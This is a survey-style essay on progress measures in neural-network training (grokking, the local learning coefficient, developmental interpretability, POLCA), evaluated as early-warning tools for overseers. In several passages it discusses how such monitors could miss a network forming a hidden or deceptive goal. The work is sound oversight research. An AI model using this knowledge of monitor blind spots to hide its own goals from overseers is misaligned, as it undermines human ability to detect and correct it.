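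To distinguish between the accounts, Stander and colleagues changed how the networks' neurons respond to negative inputs. The neurons originally output zero for any negative input. If they detect cosets by cancellation, outputting the input's absolute value instead should help, because a negative sum is as informative as a positive one. The change cut the average loss from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$. The matrix account does not predict this improvement, but the coset account has gaps too. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) points out that many different settings of a neuron would cancel on the right pairs, and that some would also nearly cancel on wrong pairs and so perform badly. The coset account does not establish that the network has learned one of the better settings. It also leaves out the bias term (a constant added to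 each neuron's input), although the networks had one.

If the matrix account is wrong, measures derived from a mistaken mechanism looked thoroughly successful. Averaged over four seeds on $S_5$, the networks of Chughtai and colleagues had a test loss of about $10^{-5}$. Restricted loss was even lower, about $2\times10^{-7}$, and excluded loss was 11.7, far worse than guessing at random. These figures show only that the networks rely on a particular subspace. They would be much the same whether the networks used it to multiply matrices or to count cosets, because the filter keeps the subspace regardless of what the networks compute in it.

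An overseer who only wants an alarm might not mind being wrong about the mechanism, because her measure would still move when the capability formed, though not for the reasons she believed. The mistake matters when she relies on the mechanism to predict how the network will behave under new conditions, as the experiment with negative inputs shows.

A better account of the mechanism need not give an earlier warning, either. Stander and colleagues defined a measure of how far a neuron's values $f$ concentrate on the cosets of a subgroup $H$:

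$$C_H(f) = \frac{\sum_{\text{cosets}} \mathrm{Var}[f \text{ within the coset}]}{\mathrm{Var}[f]}.$$

The measure is near zero for a perfect coset neuron. $S_5$ has only 156 subgroups, so a computer can try them all, and the observer needn't know which one matters. In the plotted run, described as representative, the median value stayed around 1 and collapsed only as the held-out loss was approaching a small value.

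### A measure that cannot tell two algorithms apart

Even on modular addition, the rotation algorithm is not the only solution. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that small changes to the architecture or the starting weights can lead networks to different algorithms on the same training data. They called the rotation algorithm the Clock and a second one the Pizza.

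A Pizza network places $a$ and $b$ on a circle, as a Clock does, but then takes the midpoint between them. If the two points sit at angles $A$ and $B$, the line from the centre through the midpoint has angle $(A+B)/2$, which is enough to work out the sum. The midpoint's distance from the centre is $|\cos((A-B)/2)|$, so the signal is weak when $a$ and $b$ lie nearly opposite each other. In idealised form, the two algorithms give the following logits at frequency $k$:

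$$\text{Clock:}\quad \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

$$\text{Pizza:}\quad |\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Suppose that somebody applies the restricted loss of Nanda's team to a Pizza network.

The filter keeps only waves in $a+b$. Over the complete table, $a-b$ varies independently of $a+b$, so the filter replaces the first factor with its average, about $2/\pi \approx 0.64$. This leaves $0.64\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, a slightly weaker Clock. Restricted loss would fall as the Pizza formed, and the observer would conclude that a Clock was forming.

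Because the loss is a convex function of the logits, averaging them over pairs with the same right answer cannot raise the average loss. The filtered network would therefore do at least as well as the real one, and the observer would probably dismiss what the filter removed as noise, although it is what distinguishes a Pizza from a Clock. Excluded loss would also be misleading. With a single frequency, the leftover logits favour the right answer for about 56% of pairs but count against it for the other 44%, so excluded loss would rise, as it does for a Clock.

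Here, both measures would show that the network was learning a solution, but not which algorithm. To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues used other statistics, including one that checks whether the correct answer's logit depends on $a-b$. Nobody would have thought to check this before suspecting a second algorithm.

### Computing the target before training

A measure could avoid these disputes if its target followed from the task alone. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, calculated such a target for group tasks before training. For each irreducible representation $\rho$ of a group $G$, a classical formula gives a projector, a matrix that extracts the part of the embedding belonging to $\rho$:

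$$P_\rho = \frac{d_\rho}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\overline{\chi_\rho(g)}\,R(g).$$

Here $d_\rho$ is the size of the representation's matrices, $\chi_\rho(g)$ is the trace of the matrix for $g$ (the bar denotes the complex conjugate), and $R(g)$ is the matrix that sends each element $x$ to $gx$. All of these come from the group's multiplication table. For modular addition, the projector projects onto the cosine and sine of one frequency.

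The team then required the chosen representations to distinguish all elements of the group, which rules out using the sign representation alone. On $S_5$, this leaves two smallest candidates, each taking up 16 of the embedding's 120 dimensions. Jeong and colleagues call such a target the right subspace. The target is the same whether the network multiplies matrices or counts cosets. They credit *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* with reconciling these two descriptions.

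The subspace matters for how the network learns. In 20 ordinary runs on $S_5$, the median network reached 95% test accuracy at step 64,050. When the team confined the embedding to the right subspace from the start, the median fell to step 150. Shifting the starting weights towards a random subspace of the same size did not speed up learning. In the ordinary runs, the embeddings moved towards the right subspace long before test accuracy rose, and all 20 converged on the same candidate.

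This is the best case for the reply, since the researchers fixed the target without looking at any finished network on the task. But the target works less well as a warning. The natural measure to watch is alignment, the share of the embedding's squared size that lies in the right subspace. It starts at about 0.13 by chance, and its median was 0.545 when the networks generalised. Eight of the 20 runs ended between 0.33 and 0.58 and still generalised fully, so a threshold of 0.6 would presumably have missed them.

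Timing is harder still. Jeong and colleagues fitted the step $\tau$ at which a network generalises to its starting alignment $\alpha_0$ with the formula

$$\tau = t_0 + C\alpha_0^{-p}.$$

The formula was fitted only to runs with altered starting weights, yet it predicted the ordinary runs' median generalisation step to within 1.4%. But the ordinary runs all started close to chance alignment and generalised anywhere between steps 27,600 and 160,500. The formula can't be used to predict where in that range a particular run will fall.

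The sign representation was misleading here too. At step 10,000 it made up 96% of the group-related part of the logits, although a network that relied on it alone could not exceed 1/60 accuracy. The representation the network eventually used to solve the task overtook it only shortly before the network generalised.

Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the right subspace is undefined for tasks without algebraic structure. Even on group tasks, the projector does no better than a random subspace when the inputs first pass through an ordinary encoder. A more basic limit for oversight is that the calculation starts from the table of right answers. It shows where a network will end up if it learns the task it was given, but a network that was also acquiring some other goal could show normal alignment.

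### An exact rule and a late signal

Knowing the task's rule doesn't guarantee an early signal of the network's progress. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained small networks on parity matching, where the input is two numbers from 0 to 47 and the label indicates whether they have the same parity. The training set contained 267 of the 2,304 possible pairs.

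The correct answers form a checkerboard on the $48\times48$ grid of pairs, so there is no need to look up key frequencies. Lin and Wang defined restricted loss by keeping only the average logit and the part of the logits that matches the checkerboard. This definition is the same for every seed and uses no information from a trained network.

They computed it in four runs. Restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did. They evaluated the networks every 25 epochs at that stage, so the lead time was about two readings in a run of 10,000 epochs. Excluded loss fell until around generalisation, then rose. Measures in the style of Barak and colleagues did no better. The overall movement of the weights levelled off early, and the checkerboard pattern in the last hidden layer remained near zero until the network generalised.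 The size of the weights was not useful as an early sign either, since across 30 runs it stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau.

The choice of runs may have contributed to the short lead. Of 1,000 training runs, 177 reached 95% test accuracy by the end, and 105 of those also had a long plateau and a sharp transition. Lin and Wang used the first 30 of these 105, and the four runs come from the same selection. Requiring a sharp transition might favour runs in which everything happens at once. Because of the selection, the results also don't show how often a measure would raise a false alarm in the many runs that never generalised.

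Something did change during the plateau, though. At regular intervals, Lin and Wang copied the complete state of a run and made ten branches. In each branch, they raised or lowered the weight decay by up to 5% for 500 epochs, then restored it and continued training. They recorded how much earlier or later each branch generalised than the original run.

Branches that started early in the plateau showed no consistent relation between weight decay and when the network generalised. In branches that started from about epoch 5,000 in the main example, the higher the researchers set the weight decay, the earlier the network generalised. This ordering appeared about 4,000 epochs before the original run reached 90% test accuracy, while accuracy was still at chance. It also appeared on sparse parity and on modular addition, where the researchers used 16 seeds without any selection, so the selection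 of runs does not explain it.

Lin and Wang also compared the weights of each branch with those of the original run, taking both when they reached 95% test accuracy. For early branches, a straight line between the two sets of weights often passed through a region of high test loss, a sign that the branch had found a rather different solution. For later branches, this rise in loss shrank towards zero. By then, a brief change in weight decay could still shift when the network generalised, but it had little effect on the kind of solution the network found. The solution seems to have been settled well before the standard measures moved.

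Researchers can't determine the ordering from a checkpoint alone. To learn how the network at epoch 5,000 responds, they have to train every branch until it generalises, which may take thousands of epochs. The main example required 3,310 branches. An overseer could pause the original run and train ten branches in isolation, so that the warning came before the original network changed. But by the time she could compute the response, she would have up to ten networks that had already gone through the change and that she could examine directly.

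## General measures that name no mechanism

Some measures require no theory of the task and can be defined before a run begins, because their formulas use only things that every network has, such as weights, neurons and a loss. The simplest is the sum of squared weights, but it fell during grokking in one addition experiment and grew in another. Researchers have proposed more refined measures that might track learning more reliably.

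A general measure may still need specific information. Some take only the network and its inputs, others also take the correct answers, and a few need correct answers to questions kept out of training. This matters for oversight because someone looking for an unanticipated goal has plenty of inputs but no list of the answers that goal would produce.

### Sparsity, weight entropy and synergy

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, proposed three measures that need no labels. Activation sparsity is the share of a layer's neurons whose output falls below a chosen threshold, averaged over the training inputs. Approximate local circuit complexity is the change in the network's output probabilities when a random 10% of a layer's weights become zero. Absolute weight entropy needs only the weights:

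$$H = -\sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}| \log |w_{ij}|.$$

The main test used a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, in a set-up Liu and colleagues had designed to produce grokking. Sparsity levelled off just before the network began to generalise, and weight entropy fell sharply as it did. Golechha then altered the loss to reward large weights. The network still grokked, and weight entropy still fell, although the sum of squared weights kept rising.

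That is some evidence that the new measures are better than the sum of squared weights. But weight entropy is not a true entropy, because the weights do not add up to one. It is also hard to interpret. A weight of 0.1 contributes 0.23 to the sum, a weight of 0.37 contributes 0.37, and a weight of 1 contributes nothing. The sum therefore falls both when medium-sized weights shrink and when they grow. To use sparsity during the run, an observer would have had to distinguish the levelling-off that mattered from any other pause in the curve.

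Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked at how neurons share information. Neurons are redundant if they carry the same information, and synergistic if they carry information together that none of them carries alone. For $n$ variables $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$, the team used a quantity called O-information,

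$$\Omega = (n-2)H(Z) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[H(Z_j) - H(Z_{-j})\big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy (the amount of uncertainty, in bits) and $Z_{-j}$ stands for all the variables except $Z_j$. Three copies of one coin toss have $\Omega = 1$, which indicates redundancy. Now take two separate coin tosses and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of these variables look unrelated, but together the three obey a rule, and $\Omega = 2 - 3 = -1$, which indicates synergy.

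Clauw and colleagues trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 97. They sorted the 250 hidden neurons into ten groups with similar activity and searched every combination of groups for the lowest and highest O-information. Computing O-information requires inputs but no correct answers. With weight decay of 0.1 or 2, synergy peaked early in training and the networks later grokked. With weight decay of 10 or 50, synergy was lower and the networks never grokked.

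This is what an early warning should look like, but it rests on very few settings, and Clauw and colleagues say the idea needs testing on more models and with statistical tests. Weight decay as strong as 50 might also stop a network from learning much, in which case the ordinary training curve would have distinguished the failures just as well. A harder test would compare networks that all fit their training data, only some of which go on to generalise.

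### Representation and readout

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, divide a network into two parts and track each separately. For an input $x$, the network computes

$$f(x) = W\phi(x).$$

The representation $\phi(x)$ is the list of numbers that reaches the final layer. The readout $W$ is the final layer, which turns those numbers into scores for the possible answers. A network could have a good representation and still fail because its readout fits the training examples too closely.

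Their main measure of the representation is the critical dimension. To compute it, they group the representations of many inputs by the correct answer and project them onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary still separates the groups at least half the time. A low value means that the groups are so well separated that they often stay separable even when projected onto a few random dimensions.

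This is stricter than asking whether some boundary works. Suppose two round or oval clouds of points lie in a plane with their centres 4 units apart, and each has a standard deviation of 1 along the line between the centres. The best boundary classifies 97.7% of the points correctly, no matter how far the clouds spread sideways. If we project the points onto a line at 45 degrees to the one between the centres, the best accuracy is 97.5% when the sideways standard deviation is 0.2, but only 65% when it is 5. The critical dimension distinguishes these two cases, even though the best boundary is equally accurate in both.

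Two further measures involve the readout. The linear-probe gap compares the network's accuracy with that of a new final layer trained on the same examples with the representation frozen. If the new layer does much better, the network's original final layer makes poor use of the representation. Kernel alignment measures how closely the similarities between representations match the pattern of correct answers. Chou and colleagues computed it separately for training and held-out data, because a large difference indicates that the readout is learning in a direction that favours the training examples.

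The measures were applied to addition modulo 113, to combining rearrangements of five objects and to sparse parity with three relevant positions out of 40. The critical dimension declined throughout training, whereas a rival explanation of grokking predicts that the representation barely changes on these tasks until the network begins to generalise. About 20% to 80% of the total decline on training inputs came before the network began to generalise, as did 5% to 50% of the decline on held-out inputs. The alignment difference peaked around when training accuracy reached 100%, then faded as the networks generalised. It was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking.

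These results support the claim that learning continued through the plateau, and they make no reference to frequencies or cosets. They are less useful for warning, because the percentages compare each decline with its final size, which nobody knows during the run. An observer who had seen the critical dimension fall from, say, 60 to 50 could not tell whether it would stop at 45 or continue to 10. Where only 5% of the decline on held-out inputs came early, the observer would have seen little change.

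Chou and colleagues describe the measures as task-agnostic, meaning that they use no structure of the task beyond its labels. But the labels largely determine which skills the measures can detect. On modular addition, the method groups together all pairs with the same sum. If the network were also learning to sort pairs by whether the first number is even, the critical dimension might stay the same, or even rise because pairs with the same sum would spread further apart. An observer could detect this second skill by regrouping the inputs, but only after thinking of that skill. Likewise, anyone who can sort inputs by the answers a hidden goal would produce has already identified that goal.

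General measures can reveal changes in a representation that performance curves hide. Chou and colleagues re-examined the MNIST example of Liu and colleagues, in which test accuracy stays low for a long time and then climbs to around 80%. During the delay, the accuracy of a newly trained final layer fell and the critical dimension rose, so the representation was getting worse. The example uses only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images and multiplies the starting weights by more than four. When Chou and colleagues returned to standard training, both the delay and the decline in the representation disappeared. They conclude that the grokking was spurious, because the late rise in accuracy did not come from hidden improvement in the representation.

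This is a problem for Golechha's measures, since their main test used the same MNIST recipe. The measures may track a network's recovery from a bad start rather than the kind of hidden progress that occurs in modular addition. Golechha also reports limited results on film reviews, again with a set-up from Liu and colleagues. Chou and colleagues suggest that signs of spurious learning could one day help to detect misalignment before deployment, but they leave this to future work.

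### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) requires neither held-out data nor a grouping of the inputs. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded for models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Neural networks are such models. For instance, if a neuron's output has a weight of zero, the weights leading into that neuron can change without affecting the network's answers.

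Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the theory to individual trained networks. Let $w^*$ be a setting of the weights at which the loss is lower than or equal to the loss anywhere nearby. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1},$$

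where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a positive whole number. The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. When $m=1$, the logarithm drops out and $V(\varepsilon)$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$.

With a single weight $w$, the volume is just a length. If the loss is $w^2$, it stays within $\varepsilon$ as long as $w$ lies between $-\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. The length is $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, the length is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. The second valley is flatter at the bottom, so it loses less of its length when we tighten the permitted loss:

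| Permitted loss $\varepsilon$ | Length if the loss is $w^2$ | Length if the loss is $w^4$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| Reduction | 100-fold | 10-fold |

For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with $d$ weights, $\lambda = d/2$, so each weight adds one half. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. We can therefore think of the LLC as half the number of weights that the loss constrains, with each loosely constrained weight counting as a fraction of a weight. The LLC also measures complexity, because halving a small permitted loss means that we need about $\lambda$ more bits to specify the weights.

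The logarithm appears when flat directions cross. For example, if a tiny network outputs $w_1 w_2 x$ and the correct output is always zero, its loss is proportional to $w_1^2 w_2^2$, which stays low if either weight is near zero. If the loss is exactly $w_1^2w_2^2$ and both weights lie between −1 and 1, the low-loss region is a cross with area $4\varepsilon^{1/2}(1+\tfrac12\ln(1/\varepsilon))$. Here, $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$.

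The LLC, $\lambda$, could serve as a progress measure that does not require the observer to know what the mechanism is. It should rise when a network develops a new mechanism, because the mechanism usually depends on weights that did not matter before, and fall when the network simplifies its solution.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can compute $V(\varepsilon)$ directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander around $w^*$ and record how much the loss rises on average. If $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, their estimate is

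$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L_n(w)\big] - L_n(w^*)\Big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\ln n}.$$

The average runs over settings $w$ drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

A program draws these settings by starting at the checkpoint and taking many small steps. Each step combines a move in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples, a pull of strength $\gamma$ back towards $w^*$, and random noise. After an initial period, the program averages the loss over the settings it visits. If many directions leave the loss unchanged, the average rises little and the estimate is low. With a million examples, $n\beta$ is about 72,400, so an average rise of 0.001 in the loss gives an LLC of about 72.

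The one-weight cases show why this works. If we ignore the pull towards $w^*$, the average of $w^2$ under the first loss is $1/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/2. Under the second loss, the average of $w^4$ is $1/(4n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/4.

The estimator takes in the weights, the training data and the training loss, and it returns a single number. For a language model, the correct answers it uses are simply the next words of the training text. The observer also has to choose $\gamma$, the step size and the number of steps, but she needs no theory of what the network is learning. (Whether a deceptive goal would affect a number that depends only on the training loss is a separate matter.)

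Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, for which theorists have worked out the exact values, and found it accurate up to 100 million parameters. No exact values exist for most practical networks, including the image classifier ResNet18, so for ResNet18 they compared related networks with each other. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each training step over into the next) all gave lower values, even when the training loss was zero throughout. The measure evidently responds to something real that the loss does not show, but an alarm level that suited one run might not suit another with a different learning rate.

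The LLC is also difficult to use during training because its definition assumes that the weights are at a minimum, and at a typical checkpoint they have not reached one. The sampler can then find weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint, which lowers the estimate and can make it negative. A stronger pull towards $w^*$ prevents this, but the estimate then depends partly on how strong a pull the observer chose. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the pull ad hoc and notes that the sampler can take many epochs to settle. An observer would have to repeat the sampling at every checkpoint she wanted to measure.

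### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the local learning coefficient (LLC) to follow two training runs from beginning to end. The estimates were stable throughout once the pull keeping the sampler near the current weights was strong enough. One network was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 and was trained to predict the next value from a series of points generated by a hidden linear rule plus noise.

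The team smoothed the LLC curve and used its plateaus, where the slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero, as the boundaries between stages. They set these boundaries before looking for what had changed inside each network and in its behaviour.

| Network | Stage | Training steps | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts each token from the one before it |
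| Language | LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common short sequences and begins to use word position |
| Language | LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Begins to form heads that attend to the previous token; LLC falls |
| Language | LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads and makes better use of earlier text |
| Language | LM5 | from 17,000 | No significant change found |
| Regression | LR1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best guess that ignores the earlier points |
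| Regression | LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the earlier points |
| Regression | LR3, LR4 | 40,000–126,000 and 126,000–320,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalisation weights go to zero; LLC falls |
| Regression | LR5 | from 320,000 | No significant change found |

The researchers matched stages to events using metrics specific to each network. For LM1, they compared the language model's predictions with word-pair frequencies in the data, and the two were closest at around step 900, at the LLC curve's first plateau. For induction heads, they measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. They reported similar stage divisions with other random seeds. In the regression network, ordinary statistics of the loss surface's curvature did not show such clear boundaries.

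The stages cover the whole run, so any event must fall into one of them. An event is better evidence if it lines up with a boundary between stages, as the word-pair result does. The heads that attend to the previous token match the stages less closely, since their scores rose across both LM3 and LM4. Hoogland and colleagues say that the stages "roughly" coincided with changes in the networks.

They call the LLC an "unsupervised" alternative to the measures of Barak and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues. This seems fair for detecting changes, because the formula doesn't refer to induction heads or any other mechanism. To identify the changes, however, they needed metrics that earlier research on finished models had suggested. They also relied on hindsight when they noticed that certain heads had started to work together during LM2, before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns.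 They knew which heads to examine because those heads later formed the induction circuit.

LM5 and LR5 are stages that the researchers identified from the LLC curve but could not match to any change in their other metrics. Perhaps nothing important happened in those stages, or perhaps the metrics missed it. An overseer who saw an unexplained movement in the LLC would face the same uncertainty. Hoogland and colleagues also expect only large-scale changes to produce visible plateaus, so an uneventful curve would not prove that nothing had changed.

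The regression network's later stages are perhaps the most encouraging result for oversight. During LR3 and LR4, the network kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Tests on typical inputs alone would have missed the problem, but the LLC, a general measure, fell strikingly over the same period. The researchers still had to work out separately what had gone wrong. They suspect the LLC fell partly because the normalisation weights collapsed, which left the output insensitive to many other weights. The fall may therefore have reflected something that merely accompanied the loss of reliability.

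The method has not had a fair test as a warning system. Observers can recognise a plateau only after the curve starts moving again, and the smoothing uses later checkpoints as well as earlier ones. In the language model, the LLC started to fall about 2,000 steps before the stage in which induction heads formed. That might have given useful warning, but an observer at step 6,500 would have had no reason to connect the fall with induction. Barez and colleagues report that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

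### Why look for abrupt transitions?

The stage experiments belong to a research programme called developmental interpretability. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed to understand networks by following the phase transitions through which their internal structure forms. The method would first detect a transition and then trace it to a subset of the weights. Ideally, overseers would recognise something like deceptiveness as it formed and intervene or abort the run. Later researchers found a previously unknown circuit by computing the LLC for individual attention heads.

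A commenter on the proposal, johnswentworth, thought it understated the case for transitions. He argued that between transitions, a network changes slowly enough for an outside observer to extrapolate its behaviour. Extrapolation fails when a change is sudden, so overseers most need to detect sudden changes.

The argument is plausible for behaviour that changes gradually and visibly. It is weaker when the gradual change is hidden, as it was while the rotation mechanism formed in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. A warning would have been most useful during that slow phase.

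Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect sudden changes, at least in an idealised learner. This learner considers all possible weight settings at once and shifts its belief among them as it sees more examples. After $n$ examples, it favours the region with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

$$F = nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $L$ is the loss at the region's minimum and $\lambda$ is its LLC. Suppose that region A has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 10, while region B has a loss of 0.09 and an LLC of 50. With few examples, the learner prefers A because it is simpler. At about 43,000 examples, the better accuracy of B begins to outweigh its complexity. Only 1,000 examples later, the odds in favour of B are already thousands to one.

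Real training moves one setting of the weights downhill, step by step, so the theory does not directly apply. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their agenda, but conjecture that most of the abrupt changes seen in training are still phase transitions in the theory's sense, because the shape of the loss surface governs both. Vanessa Kosoy, who considers the agenda one of the most interesting in alignment research, lists the relation between the ideal learner and actual training among the theory's missing pieces. The transitions in the example also go from a lower LLC to a higher one, whereas the LLC falls in LM3, LR3 and LR4. The 2024 paper leaves a full theoretical account of these falls as an open problem.

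A critic in a forum discussion raised a more basic objection, questioning whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur when networks larger than toy models are trained. The critic accepted that many larger networks have S-shaped loss curves. But such a curve can also arise when several components must all develop before any of them is useful, without the shift between minima that the physicist's definition requires. The critic suspected this was true of induction heads.

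A defender of the programme replied that "phase transition" has two meanings. In the first, training stays near one critical point of the loss surface (where the surface is level) and then moves to another. In the second, the idealised learner's belief jumps from one region to another. Researchers had linked the two in a toy model. The defender conceded that nobody had established transitions of the second kind in larger networks, but he thought people could be reasonably confident that they exist.

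An overseer may not care which definition applies as long as the measure moves, but she should care whether important structures form abruptly at all. Hoogland and colleagues say their agenda could fail if only a few large structures, such as induction heads, form in transitions while nearly everything else accumulates gradually. Even induction heads may form less abruptly than they seem to. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced the sharp improvement. The slow build-up would give a progress measure aimed at those heads more time to provide a warning, but a search for plateaus and jumps would find little until the effects added up.

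The agenda also lists the opposite failure, in which some part of the network is in transition almost constantly and overseers need a way to decide which transitions deserve attention. The two small transformers had only five stages each, but that number depends partly on how much the researchers smoothed the curve and how flat a stretch had to be to count as a plateau. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the agenda, commented that in the group's limited experience the LLC seemed to indicate a transition earlier than training or test performance did. He did not know whether it was early enough to catch a structure as it started to form.

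## Searching a training run for changes nobody specified

A single general measure such as the LLC can change without showing what caused the change. Some researchers therefore record many curves at once, such as one for every training example or attention head, and use an algorithm to look for patterns among them, which doesn't require naming a target beforehand. If the algorithm finds a pattern, a person can examine the examples or heads involved and try to work out what the network learned.

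Such a search can still depend on hindsight. For example, an algorithm that groups curves spanning the first checkpoint to the last can't be used until training ends. People also decide what to record, how finely to divide it and what to call the result.

### Splitting the loss by example and by direction

An average loss curve can look smooth even if the network learns in jumps. If a hundred skills each cause a sudden drop on a few examples, and the drops come at different times, the average simply declines. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) to recover the separate drops. It splits the loss by example and also by direction in weight space, since one example may need several skills. The procedure is as follows:

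1. At regular intervals, find the direction in which the loss surface curves most sharply, ignoring directions already on the list, and add it to the list.
2. For each example and each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, estimate how much of the change in loss came from movement along each direction.
3. Add these contributions up over time. This gives one curve for every combination of example and direction.
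4. Drop the directions along which the average loss rose between the first checkpoint and the last. Within each remaining direction, drop the examples whose loss rose.
5. For each direction separately, cluster the examples whose curves have similar shapes.
6. Read the examples in each cluster and try to describe what they share.

In step 2, the contribution of direction $b$ to the loss on example $x$ is approximately

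$$\langle b, \nabla L(x; w_t)\rangle \,\langle b, w_{t+1}-w_t\rangle.$$

The first factor is the slope of the example's loss along $b$, and the second is the distance the weights moved along $b$. The team also corrects for curvature, but this makes little difference. Suppose the weights move 0.1 along one direction and 0.2 along another. Example A has slopes of −4 and 0, and example B has slopes of 0 and −2. The loss falls by 0.4 on both examples, so their ordinary loss curves look the same. POLCA attributes the fall to the first direction for A and to the second for B.

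Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried the method on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 output digits from 1,250 sums not used for training and found 50 directions over 10,000 steps. When they clustered the ordinary loss curves, they recovered each digit's position in the answer, because networks learn the positions at different times, but not which digits involved a carry. In the best of these clusters, 51.4% of the digits involved a carry, which is hardly better than chance, since random sums carry into 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits. In the best POLCA cluster, the share was 97.3%.

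The team had listed carrying as a skill before the search, and they used the carry labels to pick the best cluster. But the clustering algorithm had no access to those labels, and it only accepted clusters of at least 150 digits, so a few chance matches can't explain the result. An earlier method that allocates changes in loss to individual weights reached 79.2%.

The evidence that the clusters reflect sudden breakthroughs is weaker. The team found the point where each curve accelerated most and called a cluster's breakthrough hidden if that point came, on average, after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off. Of the POLCA clusters, 35.5% had a hidden breakthrough, while none of the clusters of ordinary loss curves did. But every curve has a point of greatest acceleration, however gentle, so this test can count a gradual change as a breakthrough. The comparison with random directions,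 for which the figure was 3.1%, is more convincing.

The second experiment comes closer to an open search. The team trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia, without a list of skills to recover, and followed 12,600 tokens. They began with 30 directions and dropped four along which the loss had risen. Of the 26 directions left, 22 had at least one cluster that a program could describe in simple terms using parts of speech, such as "one token after a punctuation mark". One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on appositives (noun phrases that rename the one before) mirrored the loss on similar noun phrases that were not appositives, such as items in a list. Clustering the ordinary loss curves revealed only a simple skill, continuing nouns that span several tokens.

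The method found a cluster of appositives that nobody had asked for, which counts in its favour. The figure of 22 out of 26 is harder to interpret because there is no comparison with random groups of tokens, some of which would presumably also fit a simple label. The labels also limit what the program can recognise. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect the directions without a simple label to contain skills too, but these would need a description other than parts of speech. Labels based on parts of speech and punctuation would probably miss a disposition to deceive.

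### Dividing a run into phases

Another way to search is to look for when a run moves from one distinct state to another. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, described training as a sequence of hidden states. They computed 14 statistics from the weights at each checkpoint, such as the average size of the weights and how much they vary. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that every checkpoint belongs to one of a few states, each state has its own typical statistics, and the next state depends only on the current one. To choose the number of states, they compared models on held-out runs and used a standard criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra states.

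On modular addition, with the same set-up as Nanda and colleagues and 40 random seeds, this produced six states. All the runs started in one state and reached a low loss in another, but they took different routes. Networks that went directly between these two states generalised earliest. On this route, the size of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations, whereas on the slower routes it first fell by either 0.59 or 2.08. A simple alarm with a threshold for this fall would therefore have grouped the fastest route with one of the slower ones.

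The share of time a run spent in each state explained 97.7% of the variation in when the networks generalised. Hu and colleagues point out that this is not a forecast, because the shares are calculated from the complete run. The relationship is also partly automatic, since a network that generalises later will tend to spend more time in the states before generalisation.

The most interesting result for oversight comes from five training runs of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds. The hidden Markov model divided the runs into two groups without being set up to look for a split. In two runs, the average weight first fell, and in the other three it rose, before all five converged to roughly the same value. The training loss fell at about the same rate in all five, so it did not reveal this difference. The finished models are known to differ in gender bias and in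 how well they adapt to new tasks, so the split might matter, but Hu and colleagues did not establish a connection.

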